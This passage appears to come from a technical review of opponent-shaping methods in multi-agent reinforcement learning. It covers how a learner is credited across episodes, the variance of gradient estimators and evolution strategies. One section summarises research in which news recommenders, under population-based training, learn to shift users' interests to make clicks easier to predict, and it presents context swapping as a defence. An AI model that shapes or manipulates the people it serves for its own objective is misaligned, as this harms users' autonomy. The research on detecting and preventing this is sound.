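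| Rule | Current game's reward | Later rewards | Weight in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| COALA-PG | divided by 16 | average over 16 games | +0.125 |
| M-FOS | full size | average over 16 games | −0.8125 |
| Batch-unaware | full size | own game only | −0.8125, then divided by 16 |

The M-FOS and batch-unaware rules have the same average direction here because the action helps every later game equally. In general, both make an action more likely on average only if its total later benefit exceeds $B$ times its immediate loss. In this example, their average updates would have the correct sign with a batch of one or two games and the wrong sign with any batch larger than three.

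The error resembles heavy discounting, but an ordinary discount gives each episode a fixed weight relative to the next. The M-FOS rule instead gives too much weight to whichever episode the leader is in, a pattern economists call present bias. For example, a reward in episode 5 counts for only a sixteenth of its proper relative weight when the leader evaluates an action in episode 4, but it counts in full when the leader evaluates an action in episode 5.

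### Where the M-FOS rule comes from

The M-FOS paper doesn't explain how the method handles the learner's batch. Khan and colleagues noted that M-FOS averages over a batch of games without discussing or formalising the step, and Meulemans and colleagues later reconstructed the rule from the public code. Their formulas, appendix and measurements all show that the rule gives too much weight to the current episode, although one sentence in their paper mistakenly says that it gives too much weight to future episodes.

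M-FOS did very well in its original prisoner's dilemma experiments, where this error couldn't arise. Lu and colleagues calculated each episode's return exactly from the two policies instead of sampling games, so they had no batch of parallel games sharing one learner. M-FOS scored −0.51 per round against a naive learner, which scored −2.14. Mutual cooperation gives −1 per round and mutual defection gives −2.

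M-FOS also shaped a learner in the Coin Game, where Lu and colleagues did train it on sampled play. It scored 44.3 against a PPO learner, which scored −24.6, while two PPO learners playing each other scored about 4 each. Over a trial, the PPO learner became more likely to pick up coins of its own colour. The weighting error therefore doesn't prevent shaping in every game, but it should matter most when influencing the learner requires giving up reward in the current episode, as in the example above.

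### Measuring the imbalance

To check the analysis, Meulemans and colleagues split the gradient into the part from the current episode's return and the part from later episodes, and tracked the ratio of their sizes during training. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma in a population that contained naive learners and other leaders. Each update used 2,048 trials instead of the usual 128 to reduce noise in the gradients.

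With COALA-PG, the part from later episodes and the part from the current episode stayed balanced. With the M-FOS and batch-unaware rules, the part from later episodes was very small compared with the other. This agrees with the algebra. When a leader faces a naive learner, leaving out the factor of $1/B$ makes the current-episode part 16 times as large at any given policy, so the ratio of the later-episode part to the current-episode part is a sixteenth of what it should be.

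The leaders using these rules still received some credit for influencing the learner, but that part of the gradient was so small that the incentive to take points immediately could easily outweigh it.

### Tests against naive learners

Meulemans and colleagues then used each rule to train leaders against only naive learners. As before, each prisoner's dilemma trial had 20 episodes of 10 rounds, with 16 games in parallel. The naive learners started from a fixed pool of ten policies and learned with an actor-critic algorithm. All the leaders used the same kind of recurrent network and trained with PPO for 3,000 updates. The experiment therefore compares the M-FOS update rule with the other two rules, but does not test the original two-network M-FOS design.

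For each rule, the researchers searched over learning rates, discounts and other settings, using three runs per combination, and reported five new runs with the best settings. The same settings worked best for every rule, so unequal tuning is unlikely to explain the results.

Leaders trained with COALA-PG earned considerably more than the others. They rarely defected early in their trials, while they were teaching the learner to cooperate, and they exploited that cooperation towards the end. Leaders trained with the M-FOS rule defected from the beginning. They collected the immediate point in each round but lost the larger gains they would have made later from a cooperative learner. The batch-unaware rule performed identically to the M-FOS rule, as the example suggests.

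The second test used CleanUp-lite, in which teaching the learner takes a coordinated series of actions. Two players move around a grid of 20 cells with a river on one side and an orchard on the other. A player earns a reward of 1 for each apple it picks. Patches of dirt build up in the river. Each one lowers the chance that a new apple appears, and with three patches no apples grow. Every episode starts with three patches, so someone has to clean before anyone can pick apples, and each player would prefer the other to do it. A player can also zap the other from up to two cells away. A zap succeeds 90% of the time and freezes the other player for five steps.

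A trial consisted of 100 episodes of 64 steps, with 32 games in parallel. COALA-PG leaders again earned more than leaders trained with the other rules. They taught the naive learners to zap less and to do more of the cleaning than the leaders did. The river was cleaner and there were more apples, so the naive learners also earned more than they did with the other leaders, which means the teaching was not purely exploitative.

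Lee and colleagues provide a partial independent check. No code had been released, so they rebuilt COALA-PG from the paper and tested it on the experiment with naive learners alone. Their two runs reached returns of 1.38 and 1.40, above the 0.40 needed to pass, and learned faster than the published curve. They couldn't reproduce the results for populations that mix naive learners with other leaders.

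They also entered their version in their prisoner's dilemma tournament, where it came last of nine. It scored 2.02 per round against the naive learner, compared with 3.88 for M-FOS and 3 for mutual cooperation. This is weak evidence against the COALA-PG gradient, because the tournament differed from training. Trials had 50 episodes of 20 rounds instead of 20 episodes of 10, and the naive learner took exact gradient steps instead of learning from a batch. M-FOS could also read its opponent's policy after every episode, and had trained on exact returns, so the weighting error didn't affect it.

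The extra information can't be the whole explanation. Shaper, the recurrent leader from Khan and colleagues, used only its own history, as COALA-PG did, and still earned 3.53 against the naive learner. It had trained in the tournament's format. Most likely, the COALA-PG leader had learned to influence one kind of learner over one length of trial, and this didn't transfer well.

### Carrying credit past the end of an episode

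A correct formula can still fail in ordinary reinforcement learning code, which assumes that nothing after an episode depends on what happened in it. When an episode ends, the environment sends a "done" signal, and the code resets the running return to zero. A leader trained this way could remember the whole trial, but it would get no credit for changing the learner. Meulemans and colleagues therefore ignore the done signals between episodes and end the return only when the trial ends.

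COALA-PG calculates its weights by working backwards through the trial with two kinds of running total. The first is kept separately for each game and sums that game's rewards, divided by $B$. The second sums the undivided rewards, averaged over all games in the batch. Whenever the calculation crosses from one episode into the previous one, it replaces each game's own total with the batch average. Omitting the division by $B$ gives the M-FOS rule, and omitting the replacement as well gives the batch-unaware rule. The three rules therefore differ by two settings in the same short program, and a mistake in either would be easy to miss.

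Discounting can also remove the credit. A discount of 0.99 per round is common, but in a trial of 200 rounds it reduces a reward 190 rounds later to 15% of its value. With a discount of 0.999, a reward 200 rounds later keeps 82% of its value. A reward 6,400 steps later, the length of a CleanUp-lite trial, keeps less than 0.2%. Meulemans and colleagues tried 0.999 and 1 in both games and chose 1.

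M-FOS partly avoids this problem because each step of its meta-game is a whole episode. Lu and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.96 per round within an episode and 0.99 from one episode to the next. The last of 100 episodes therefore counted for 37% as much as the first. A leader that uses a single network for the whole trial could also use separate discount factors, so that long episodes don't lead it to undervalue the learner's future behaviour.

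*Generalised advantage estimation*, a standard way to combine observed rewards with a critic's predictions, introduces another kind of decay. It gives a weight of $\lambda^k$ to the critic's prediction error $k$ steps later. If $\lambda$ is below 1, the leader learns about effects in the distant future mainly from the critic's predictions, so it will miss those effects if the predictions don't account for how the learner will change. Meulemans and colleagues tried $\lambda$ values of 0.98 and 1 for the prisoner's dilemma, and again chose 1.

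### What the critic has to know

Without discounting, the critic's task is harder than in an ordinary game. Suppose a leader earns about 1 per round in the prisoner's dilemma trial, so that its expected remaining return is 200 at the start of episode 1 and 10 at the start of episode 20. A critic whose input covers only the current game can't distinguish these situations. It might predict 105 for both and be wrong by 95 each time, which is far more than the effect of a single move. The expected return also depends on the learner's policy, because the leader can expect much more from a learner that has begun to cooperate than from one that still defects.

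Gerstgrasser and colleagues' critic avoids this problem because it receives the state of the learner's algorithm as input. This doesn't bias the gradient as long as the critic receives only the state from before the leader acts.

The critic used by Meulemans and colleagues shares the leader's recurrent network and has to infer the learner's state from the history of one game. The other 15 games contribute most of the learner's next update, but they aren't part of the critic's input, so it can never fully predict that update.

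They trained the critic to predict the ordinary return of a single game over the rest of the trial, rather than the quantity in brackets in Theorem 3.1. The current game counts for only $1/B$ of that quantity, so with a large batch the critic would learn almost nothing about the game in progress. They applied the factors of $1/B$ afterwards, when they compared the critic's predictions with the actual rewards. This also lets the same critic work against other leaders, which don't update during the trial and so don't link the games. Because returns summed over a whole trial are large, they multiplied the rewards by 0.05 during training in the prisoner's dilemma.

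### When nobody intended the credit

Designers may also want to prevent an agent from getting credit for changing others. For example, a news recommender meant to predict what its users will click on could improve its accuracy by making their interests more predictable. A common safeguard is to train the agent *myopically*, crediting each decision only for its immediate result. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that this safeguard can fail if a second optimisation process runs on top of the first. "Auto-induced distributional shift" is their term for changes that an algorithm causes in its own future inputs.

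Their main test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous action:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last time** | −½ | −1 |
| **Cooperated last time** | ½ | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current reward by half a point and raises the next one by a full point. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −½. The agents learned by REINFORCE with a discount of 0, so their actions got no credit for affecting the next reward. They should therefore have learned to defect, as they did without an outer loop.

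Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, which developers use to tune settings such as learning rates. It trains many agents in parallel. Every $T$ steps, it replaces the worst-performing fifth with copies of agents from the best-performing fifth, then randomly changes every agent's settings. The reward function and the agents' own learning rule stayed the same, but many agents learned to cooperate. The researchers tested populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, and the effect was strongest with large populations and frequent selection.

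One reason is that selection can work over a longer period than the agents' own learning rule. To isolate this effect, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer REINFORCE loop that maximised the total reward over the last $T$ steps. Agents cooperated only when $T$ was greater than 1, which is when the total can include both the reward given up by cooperating and the later benefit.

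But population-based training produced cooperation even at $T = 1$, when it ranked agents by a single reward. Krueger and colleagues suggest this happens because an agent's current policy is correlated with its past actions. An agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated in the previous episode, so it probably earns 0, while an established defector probably earns −½. Selection then favours the cooperator, although no individual decision received credit for its later effect.

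The same correlation can mislead an agent without any outer loop. In another experiment, the agents used Q-learning, again with a discount of 0, and took a random action 10% of the time. In 10 of 30 runs they cooperated most of the time, and they kept doing so in much longer runs. Whenever such an agent switches to defection, it gains ½ once and then loses ½ on each further defection, so its estimate of defection's value soon falls. In those runs, the estimates for the two actions stayed nearly equal, at about −0.07. The agents always learned to defect unless they began from a particular kind of starting point, which included one artificial memory of defecting after a defection.

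Krueger and colleagues also built a simple simulation of news recommendation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing users an article increased their interest in that type, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommenders learned only to predict clicks. Adding population-based training, with 20 recommenders and selection every 10 steps, made them more accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster.

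Some of that extra change could be a side effect of better predictions, so the researchers compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Population-based training was associated with less change in the users than ordinary training when accuracy was below 60%, and with more change when it was above 60%. The researchers programmed the users' reactions into the simulation, so it can't show how large such effects would be on a real platform.

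The same thing could happen to an agent intended as a naive learner. Its own updates might never carry credit past a done signal. But if a developer selects its learning rate or saved checkpoints by their total score over many episodes with other learning agents, the selection will favour versions that happen to teach those agents to behave in ways that raise the score.

Krueger and colleagues propose a remedy called *context swapping*. They run several copies of the environment and move every agent to a different copy after each step. If an agent cooperates, the benefit goes to whichever agent arrives next, so selection no longer favours the agent that cooperated. In the prisoner's dilemma test, this reduced cooperation nearly to the level seen without an outer loop, although agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time with a population of 10 and selection at every step. It also stopped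 the Q-learning agents from settling into cooperation.

Context swapping didn't work in the news simulation. It had no significant effect on how much the users changed under population-based training, and it made recommenders without an outer loop learn less well. Krueger and colleagues think the method was unsuitable there because the copies of the environment diverged. Each recommender had changed its own users, so a policy that predicted one group well could predict the next one poorly.

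## Variance and bias in the gradient estimates

A gradient formula that credits every action correctly can still be hard to use, because the leader has to estimate the gradient from a limited number of trials. The *bias* of an estimate is the difference between its average and the true gradient. Its *variance* is the average squared distance of single estimates from their average. Running more trials reduces the effect of variance but does not change the bias.

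### How noise grows with the learner's data

In the game with one observed action, the leader plays 1 with probability $p$, the learner copies the action $X$ it sees, and the leader then draws a fresh action $A$ and earns $R = 2X - A$. At $p = \tfrac12$, the scores with respect to the log-odds are $X - \tfrac12$ and $A - \tfrac12$. With a baseline $b$, the full estimate is therefore $(R - b)(X + A - 1)$:

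| $X$ | $A$ | $R$ | Sum of scores | Estimate, $b = 0$ | Estimate, $b = \tfrac12$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | ½ |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | +1 | 1 | ½ |
| **Average** | | | | **¼** | **¼** |
| **Variance** | | | | **3/16** | **1/16** |

Both columns average to the true gradient. The squared estimates average $\tfrac14$ without the baseline and $\tfrac18$ with it. Subtracting the squared mean, $\tfrac1{16}$, gives variances of $\tfrac3{16}$ and $\tfrac1{16}$, so the baseline removes two thirds of the variance.

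Now let the learner observe $n$ of the leader's actions and respond with their average, which can be any number between 0 and 1. The leader earns twice that average minus $A$. Its expected return is still $p$, so the true gradient is the same as before, but the response term now contains $n$ scores. Write $S$ for their sum, $\sum_i (X_i - \tfrac12)$, and $W$ for $A - \tfrac12$. The return minus the baseline of $\tfrac12$ is $2S/n - W$, and the estimate of the response term is

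$$\Big(\frac{2S}{n} - W\Big)S = \frac{2S^2}{n} - WS.$$

$S^2$ averages $n/4$ and $WS$ averages zero, so the mean is $\tfrac12$ for every $n$. For the variance, the two parts are uncorrelated because $W$ is independent of $S$ and has mean zero. The variance of $WS$ is $\tfrac14 \times \tfrac n4 = \tfrac n{16}$. The fourth power of $S$ averages $(3n^2 - 2n)/16$, so $S^2$ has variance $n(n-1)/8$, and multiplying by $4/n^2$ gives $\tfrac12 - \tfrac1{2n}$. The total is

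$$\frac{n}{16} + \frac12 - \frac{1}{2n}.$$

| Observed actions $n$ | Mean | Variance | Trials needed for a standard error of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 25 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.08 | 430 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 6.7 | about 2,700 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 63 | about 25,200 |

Each trial also gets longer as $n$ grows, so the total number of observed actions rises from 25 to about 25 million.

Nearly all the growth comes from the $n/16$ term, which arises because the learning-phase scores are multiplied by the leader's final draw. That draw is independent of what the learner learned. Averaging $K$ final games against the same response reduces the term to $n/(16K)$. Using a critic that supplies the expected return against that response removes the term, and the variance then stays below $\tfrac12$ however much data the learner uses.

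A critic that tracks the learner's running average can do better still. Each observed action changes the expected return by $2(X_i - \tfrac12)/n$. Multiplying this by the action's score gives $1/(2n)$ whether the action was 0 or 1, so the $n$ contributions add up to exactly $\tfrac12$, with no noise. But if the critic predicts the same return throughout the learning phase, regardless of the learner's state, an estimator that relies entirely on its predictions gives every observed action zero credit. Only the direct term of $-\tfrac14$ remains, and the leader moves in the wrong direction.

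### Why sampled second derivatives are noisier

A leader that differentiates through a sampled learner update must estimate a mixed second derivative, and the estimate multiplies rewards by two sums of scores, one for each player. Suppose both players choose between two actions with equal probability in each of 100 rounds. Each sum of log-odds scores then has a standard deviation of 5, and their product has a standard deviation of 25. Over $T$ rounds, the standard deviation of each sum grows like $\sqrt T$, and that of the product grows like $T$.

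Suppose also that the learner receives a reward of 1 after the last round, whatever happens. This reward does not change any derivative, yet it adds noise with a standard deviation of 25 to the estimate. A baseline would remove this noise, but the original DiCE objective could not use one for higher derivatives.

*Loaded DiCE* rearranges the objective so that it can. If $G_t$ is the learner's return from round $t$ onwards, then $r_t = G_t - \gamma G_{t+1}$. Substituting this into the DiCE sum and collecting the terms in each $G_t$ gives, apart from a constant,

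$$\sum_t \gamma^{t-1}\,(m_t - m_{t-1})\,G_t,$$

where $m_t$ is the DiCE factor that always equals 1 and $m_0 = 1$. The difference $m_t - m_{t-1}$ is always zero, but its derivatives carry the scores. The method then replaces $G_t$ with an advantage, the amount by which the actions in round $t$ did better than the critic expected. The guaranteed reward in the example has an advantage of zero, so it no longer adds noise.

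With an exact critic, the estimates remain unbiased for derivatives of every order. In tests on random decision problems with five states, they needed far fewer samples than the original DiCE to approach the true derivatives. A learned critic's errors bias the estimates of both the first and second derivatives.

*Loaded DiCE* also multiplies the product of two scores by $\lambda^k$ when they are $k$ rounds apart. This discount doesn't change first derivatives. With $\lambda = 1$ the estimator keeps every pair at full weight, and with $\lambda = 0$ it keeps only pairs from the same round.

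In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, setting $\lambda = 0$ would remove the pairs that matter most. Tit-for-tat works because the leader's move in each round depends on the learner's move in the previous round, and the estimator would drop the products that link those moves. The published tests each had only one agent, a simulated running robot trained to adapt to a new task from 20 sampled episodes. Keeping every pair was too noisy in both tests. In one of them, learning was noticeably faster with a small positive $\lambda$ than with zero, although the final returns were similar.

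Opponent-shaping methods have adopted the estimator. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022), which introduced POLA, used it in all its experiments with sampled games. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024) did the same in *LOQA*, whose leader differentiates through the learner's estimated action values rather than through its updates.

### Gradients that explode without any sampling noise

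Better sampling doesn't help if the exact derivative is itself useless. Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Gradients are Not All You Need*, explain how this happens in any system that applies the same step many times. Let the learner's update be $\phi_{k+1} = U(\phi_k, \theta)$, from a fixed starting point $\phi_0$. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{d\phi_K}{d\theta} = \sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\Big(\prod_{i=k+1}^{K-1}\frac{\partial U}{\partial \phi}(\phi_i,\theta)\Big)\,\frac{\partial U}{\partial\theta}(\phi_k,\theta).$$

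The leader's influence on update $k$ passes through every later update, and each one multiplies it by a matrix of derivatives called a *Jacobian*. With one parameter, the Jacobian is a single number. If that number is always 1.1, the 99 updates after the first multiply the leader's influence on the first update by about 12,500. If it is always 0.9, they reduce that influence to about 0.00003 of its original size.

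For a gradient learner, this number is the factor $1 + \eta\,\nabla^2_\phi J^2$ from the look-ahead recursion. It exceeds 1 where the learner's return curves upwards, as it does between two competing responses, and falls below −1 where the learner badly overshoots.

Here is an example with no randomness anywhere. A learner chooses a number $x$ between 0 and 1 and earns $\tfrac32x^2 - \tfrac43x^3$, which is highest at $x = \tfrac34$. Its gradient is $3x - 4x^2$, so with a step size of 1 each update takes $x$ to $4x(1-x)$. Suppose the leader's opening play sets the learner's starting point to $\sin^2\theta$, and the leader earns $x$ after $K$ updates. The double-angle formula then gives

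$$x_K = \sin^2(2^K\theta), \qquad \frac{dx_K}{d\theta} = 2^K\sin(2^{K+1}\theta).$$

After 20 updates the derivative can be as large as a million, although the payoff stays between 0 and 1. The payoff completes a full cycle each time $\theta$ changes by 0.000003. The derivative is correct, but any step of ordinary size would give the leader an essentially arbitrary payoff. If the learner's step size were 0.1, the learner would settle at $\tfrac34$ from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1, and the derivative would shrink towards zero.

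Metz and colleagues found similar behaviour in a learned optimiser, a network that decides how to update the weights of another network. They used it to train a small image classifier on a fixed batch of data, so nothing was random. The classifier's average loss varied smoothly with the optimiser's weights over short training runs but became jagged over long ones. They picked the clearest case out of ten, and the loss was smooth along many of the directions they tried in weight space, so a long run doesn't always make the loss jagged.

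Averaging over random perturbations to the optimiser's weights made the loss smooth again, but at some weights the variance of gradients computed by differentiation still grew exponentially with the length of the run. Such a gradient is an average of very large positive and negative numbers that nearly cancel, so the number of samples needed to estimate it accurately can also grow exponentially.

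Clipping, which caps the size of a gradient before the update, prevents huge updates but doesn't correct the gradient's direction. When Metz and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot by differentiating through 400 steps of its movement, no combination of clipping and learning rate produced a useful policy. Having two learners can make the problem worse, because the product of derivatives then includes each learner's effect on the other. DUOS uses a score-function estimator for this reason.

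### The bias from stopping early

A leader can limit the explosion by differentiating through fewer updates, but it then ignores what the learner does later, which can change the sign of the leader's gradient. In Conitzer's table, LOLA's gradient with one anticipated update was $-1 + 4\eta$. The learner's gradient doesn't depend on its own policy there, so every further update adds the same amount. With $K$ updates, the leader's gradient is $-1 + 4\eta K$ until the learner's probability reaches 0 or 1. With $\eta = 0.01$, a leader that looks ahead 26 updates moves towards Down, but one that looks ahead 24 moves towards Up, and more data would not correct this error.

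Vicol, Metz and Sohl-Dickstein (2021), in *Unbiased Gradient Estimation in Unrolled Computation Graphs with Persistent Evolution Strategies*, tested a task designed so that its single parameter has early and late effects that point in opposite directions. Training failed to converge when they differentiated through 1 or 10 steps at a time, but moved in the right direction with 100.

Both problems appeared in one experiment with the four-legged robot. When Metz and colleagues cut the derivative into short pieces, the robot learned to lunge a short distance and stay on its feet. It learned nothing with long pieces, and it learned to walk only with a narrow range of lengths in between. A leader has to find such a range by trial and error, if one exists, and the right length may change as the learner's behaviour changes.

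### Perturbing parameters instead of actions

The score-function estimator learns from the randomness in the leader's individual actions. Evolution strategies put the randomness into its parameters instead. The leader draws a list $\epsilon$ of normally distributed numbers with standard deviation $\sigma$, plays a complete trial with $\theta + \epsilon$ and another with $\theta - \epsilon$, and estimates the gradient as

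$$\frac{R(\theta+\epsilon) - R(\theta-\epsilon)}{2\sigma^2}\,\epsilon.$$

On average, this estimate equals the gradient of a smoothed objective, the expected return over nearby policies, and that gradient includes the response term. Hi-C works on the same principle.

Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning*, explain that evolution strategies can give less noisy gradient estimates than action-level scores when trials are long. If single actions have little correlation with the return, the variance of either estimator is roughly the variance of the return times the variance of the score. With action-level scores, the score is a sum over all the actions, so its variance grows almost in proportion to their number. Evolution strategies use one perturbation per trial, so the variance of the score doesn't depend on the trial's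 length.

The game with $n$ observed actions makes the comparison concrete. Let the leader perturb its log-odds by plus or minus 0.5, the simplest version of the method, and divide the difference in returns by 1. The average estimate is 0.245, slightly below the true gradient of 0.25 because of the smoothing. The table compares its variance with that of the full score-function estimate, with a baseline of $\tfrac12$ and averaged over two trials so that both methods use the same amount of play:

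| Observed actions $n$ | Action-level scores | Perturbed log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 2.35 |
| 10 | 0.43 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 3.25 | 0.49 |
| 1,000 | 31.4 | 0.47 |

Perturbing the log-odds is much worse than using action-level scores when the learner sees one action, and much better when it sees 1,000. A good critic would change this comparison because it can remove most of the noise from those scores.

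Evolution strategies look better here than they would with more parameters, because this leader has only one. If the return is nearly linear over the range of the perturbations, with gradient $g$ and $d$ parameters, the variances of the estimate's $d$ components add up to $(d+1)\|g\|^2$, ignoring randomness in the games. That is 6 times the squared length of the gradient for a one-round-memory policy with five parameters, and 10,001 times for a network with 10,000 parameters.

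Salimans and colleagues argue that the difficulty depends on how many directions matter to the task, which can be far fewer than the number of parameters. Their method matched the final performance of A3C, a standard policy-gradient method, on most Atari games, but used 3 to 10 times as much data. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) cites work that applied evolution strategies to language models with billions of parameters. However, *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (2025) describes the standard algorithm as computationally infeasible for large networks and proposes a replacement, EGGROLL. *Agentic ESOpt* (2026), which applies evolution strategies to language-model agents, claims only that one source of noise stops growing with the length of the task. A long trial can still be noisy for other reasons, such as a more variable return.

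Evolution strategies also work for the chaotic learner above. Payoffs there lie between 0 and 1, so the slope estimated from the payoffs at $\theta + 0.1$ and $\theta - 0.1$ is at most 5 in magnitude, however many updates the learner makes. Averaged over many random perturbations of about that size, the estimate is close to zero, which is correct for a leader that has no dependable influence on the outcome.

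Khan and colleagues compared evolution strategies with reinforcement learning for training opponent shaping. In their large grid version of the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS earned 15.5 per episode with evolution strategies and 7.4 with reinforcement learning. In the Coin Game, the figures were 3.1 and 0.9. They concluded that only evolutionary training worked in their long games. Evolution strategies also compare whole trials, which avoids the M-FOS rule's excessive weight on the current episode, so variance may not be the whole reason for the difference.

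### Updating before the trial is over

Plain evolution strategies need a complete trial for each estimate. Truncated evolution strategies divide the trial into windows, draw a new perturbation in each, and multiply each window's return by that window's perturbation alone. The learner carries what it has learned into the next window, but the estimate gives the leader no credit for how its earlier perturbations affect later returns through that learning.

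Suppose a trial has two windows, with perturbations $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$. Cooperative play lowers the leader's return at first and raises it later, so in this example the first window's return changes by $-\epsilon_1$ and the second's by $3\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2$. Applying the same change to both windows raises the total return at a rate of $-1 + 3 - 1 = 1$. The truncated estimate multiplies the second window's return only by $\epsilon_2$, so it misses the $3\epsilon_1$ term and averages $-2$.

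Vicol and colleagues' persistent evolution strategies multiply each window's return by the sum of all perturbations so far. The second window then contributes $(3\epsilon_1 - \epsilon_2)(\epsilon_1 + \epsilon_2)/\sigma^2$, which averages $3 - 1 = 2$, so the total is correct on average. But the running sum adds noise. When Vicol and colleagues split a 10,000-character sequence into more and more windows, the variance first fell and then grew linearly.

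*Variance-Reduced Gradient Estimation via Noise-Reuse in Online Evolution Strategies* (Li, Harrison and colleagues, 2023) keeps the same perturbation for the whole trial but still produces an estimate after each window. The second window in the example then contributes $2\epsilon^2/\sigma^2$, which has the same average of 2 as the persistent version but a variance of 8 instead of 24. Li, Harrison and colleagues proved that reusing the perturbation gives the lowest variance in this family of estimators under a condition that makes the return behave almost linearly. The reduction in variance depends on how much the windows' contributions differ, so it should be large for a leader that gives up reward early and collects it later.

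In one experiment with a learned optimiser, the persistent method took 5 times as long as noise reuse to reach the same loss, and full trials took 9 times as long. Truncated evolution strategies never reached that loss, and they also failed on two simulated robots.

These tests involved optimisers, physical systems and robots. A leader facing another agent has an extra problem. If the leader updates $\theta$ after each window, the learner has adapted to a mixture of old and new policies, so the estimate no longer corresponds to any single commitment. Li and colleagues call the general effect *hysteresis* and exclude it from their proofs, although their method worked well in experiments where it was present. Small updates reduce the effect. The method also needs two copies of the same learner, one adapting to $\theta + \epsilon$ and the other to $\theta - \epsilon$, which usually requires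 a simulation.

### Variance between training runs

Researchers also use "variance" for differences in the results of repeated training runs, which can vary independently of the noise in the gradient. If agents follow exact gradients in a game with two stable outcomes, and half the runs start on each side of the boundary between them, the gradient has no variance but the runs end in two different places. Very noisy gradients with small steps, however, may bring every run to the same policy. To measure the estimator's variance, a researcher has to freeze the policies and draw many estimates at the same point, as Li and colleagues did at several stages of training.

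The distinction matters in *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Malenfant and Richards, 2026). In its Manitokan task, two agents on a grid each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn another 1 if both doors open. To get the shared reward, the first agent has to drop the key after using it. The other agent sees only the nine squares around it and can't tell whether the key it finds was left for it.

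At first, every algorithm Malenfant and Richards tried reached the shared reward less often than random play. When they added each agent's previous action to its observations, ordinary actor-critic agents learned the task, but their success varied widely across ten runs. The researchers then added a second-order term, inspired by LOLA, to account for how the shared reward depends on the other agent's changing policy. They also tested a "self-correction" version that uses only the agent's own policy.

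The correction made success rates somewhat less variable and more stable, and self-correction gave the lowest variance. Two versions of LOLA reached median success rates similar to those of self-correction during training but were less stable. Rewarding random behaviour, another common way to steady training, made little difference after the early episodes.

These figures are success rates, so they don't show that the new term makes the gradient estimate less noisy. A sampled second-order term would normally add noise. The correction may have helped by changing the average direction of the updates, which steered more runs towards sharing the key. The derivation is also fairly loose, since it assumes that the episode succeeded and divides by an average log-probability to turn one agent's gradient into a stand-in for the other's. Self-correction contains no model of the other agent, so its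 success is weak evidence that the improvement came from anticipating another agent's learning.

### The estimators compared

The bias column below is relative to the leader's return over the learner's full adaptation. "None" in the last column means the formula needs no model of the learner, but the leader must still be able to play against learners that adapt to it.

| Estimator | Bias | Main source of variance | Knowledge of the learner |
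|---|---|---|---|
| Action scores from the final game only | Omits the response term | Actions and rewards in that game | None |
| Action scores from the whole trial | None with correct credit; critic errors can add some | Number of actions the learner learns from | None, but a critic benefits from the learner's state |
| Look-ahead with DiCE | Ignores later updates; errors in the simulated learner | Products of two score sums; exploding Jacobians | Payoffs, policy and update rule |
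| Look-ahead with Loaded DiCE | As for DiCE, plus critic errors and dropped pairs if $\lambda < 1$ | As for DiCE, but a good critic reduces it | As for DiCE, plus a value function |
| Implicit gradient | Wrong if the learner hasn't settled; inverting a noisy curvature adds bias | Curvature close to zero | Payoffs and the finished response |
| Learner's action values (LOQA) | Wrong if the learner doesn't choose by those values | Sampled returns and their derivatives | Action values, or an estimate of them |
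| Evolution strategies, full trials | Smoothing, which shrinks with $\sigma$ | Number of parameters; random returns when $\sigma$ is small | None |
| Truncated evolution strategies | Smoothing; omits effects on later windows | As for full trials | None |
| Persistent evolution strategies | Smoothing; hysteresis if $\theta$ changes during the trial | As for full trials, plus accumulated perturbations | None |
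| Evolution strategies with noise reuse | As for persistent | As for full trials, without the accumulation | None |

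## Using the learner's values instead of its update rule

Simulating the learner's updates takes a lot of computation and can be noisy, and playing out whole trials takes a lot of data. A leader can avoid both if it assumes that the learner tends to choose the actions it values most. Those values depend on how the leader will react to each action, so the leader can estimate how changing its own policy would change them, and therefore the learner's choices, without modelling the learner's parameters.

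### A learner that chooses by its values

Let $Q^2(s,b)$ be the return the learner can expect if it takes action $b$ in situation $s$ and both players then follow their policies. LOQA, the method of Aghajohari and colleagues, assumes that the learner's action probabilities are a *softmax* of these values:

$$\hat\pi^2(b\mid s) = \frac{e^{Q^2(s,b)}}{\sum_{b'} e^{Q^2(s,b')}}.$$

If this learner values cooperating at 1 more than defecting, it cooperates 73% of the time. If the leader starts to reward cooperation and the difference rises to 2, the learner cooperates 88% of the time.

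In an ordinary policy gradient, the learner's action probabilities drop out because they don't contain $\theta$. Here they do contain it, so a second score appears:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t A^1_t\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t) + \nabla\log\hat\pi^2(b_t\mid s_t)\big)\Big].$$

$A^1_t$ is the leader's advantage in round $t$, which here depends on both players' actions. If the learner's action was good for the leader, the second score changes the leader's policy so that that action becomes more valuable to the learner.

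To estimate how $Q^2$ depends on $\theta$, LOQA uses the rewards that the learner collected after $b_t$ in the same episode. It multiplies each reward by the scores of the leader's actions between $b_t$ and that reward, using Loaded DiCE to reduce the noise. For the actions the learner didn't choose, it uses values from a value network and treats them as constants. This multiplies the derivative by $1-\hat\pi^2(b_t\mid s_t)$ and leaves out the leader's effect on the values of those actions. When the learner has two equally likely actions, this approximation halves the average shaping term.

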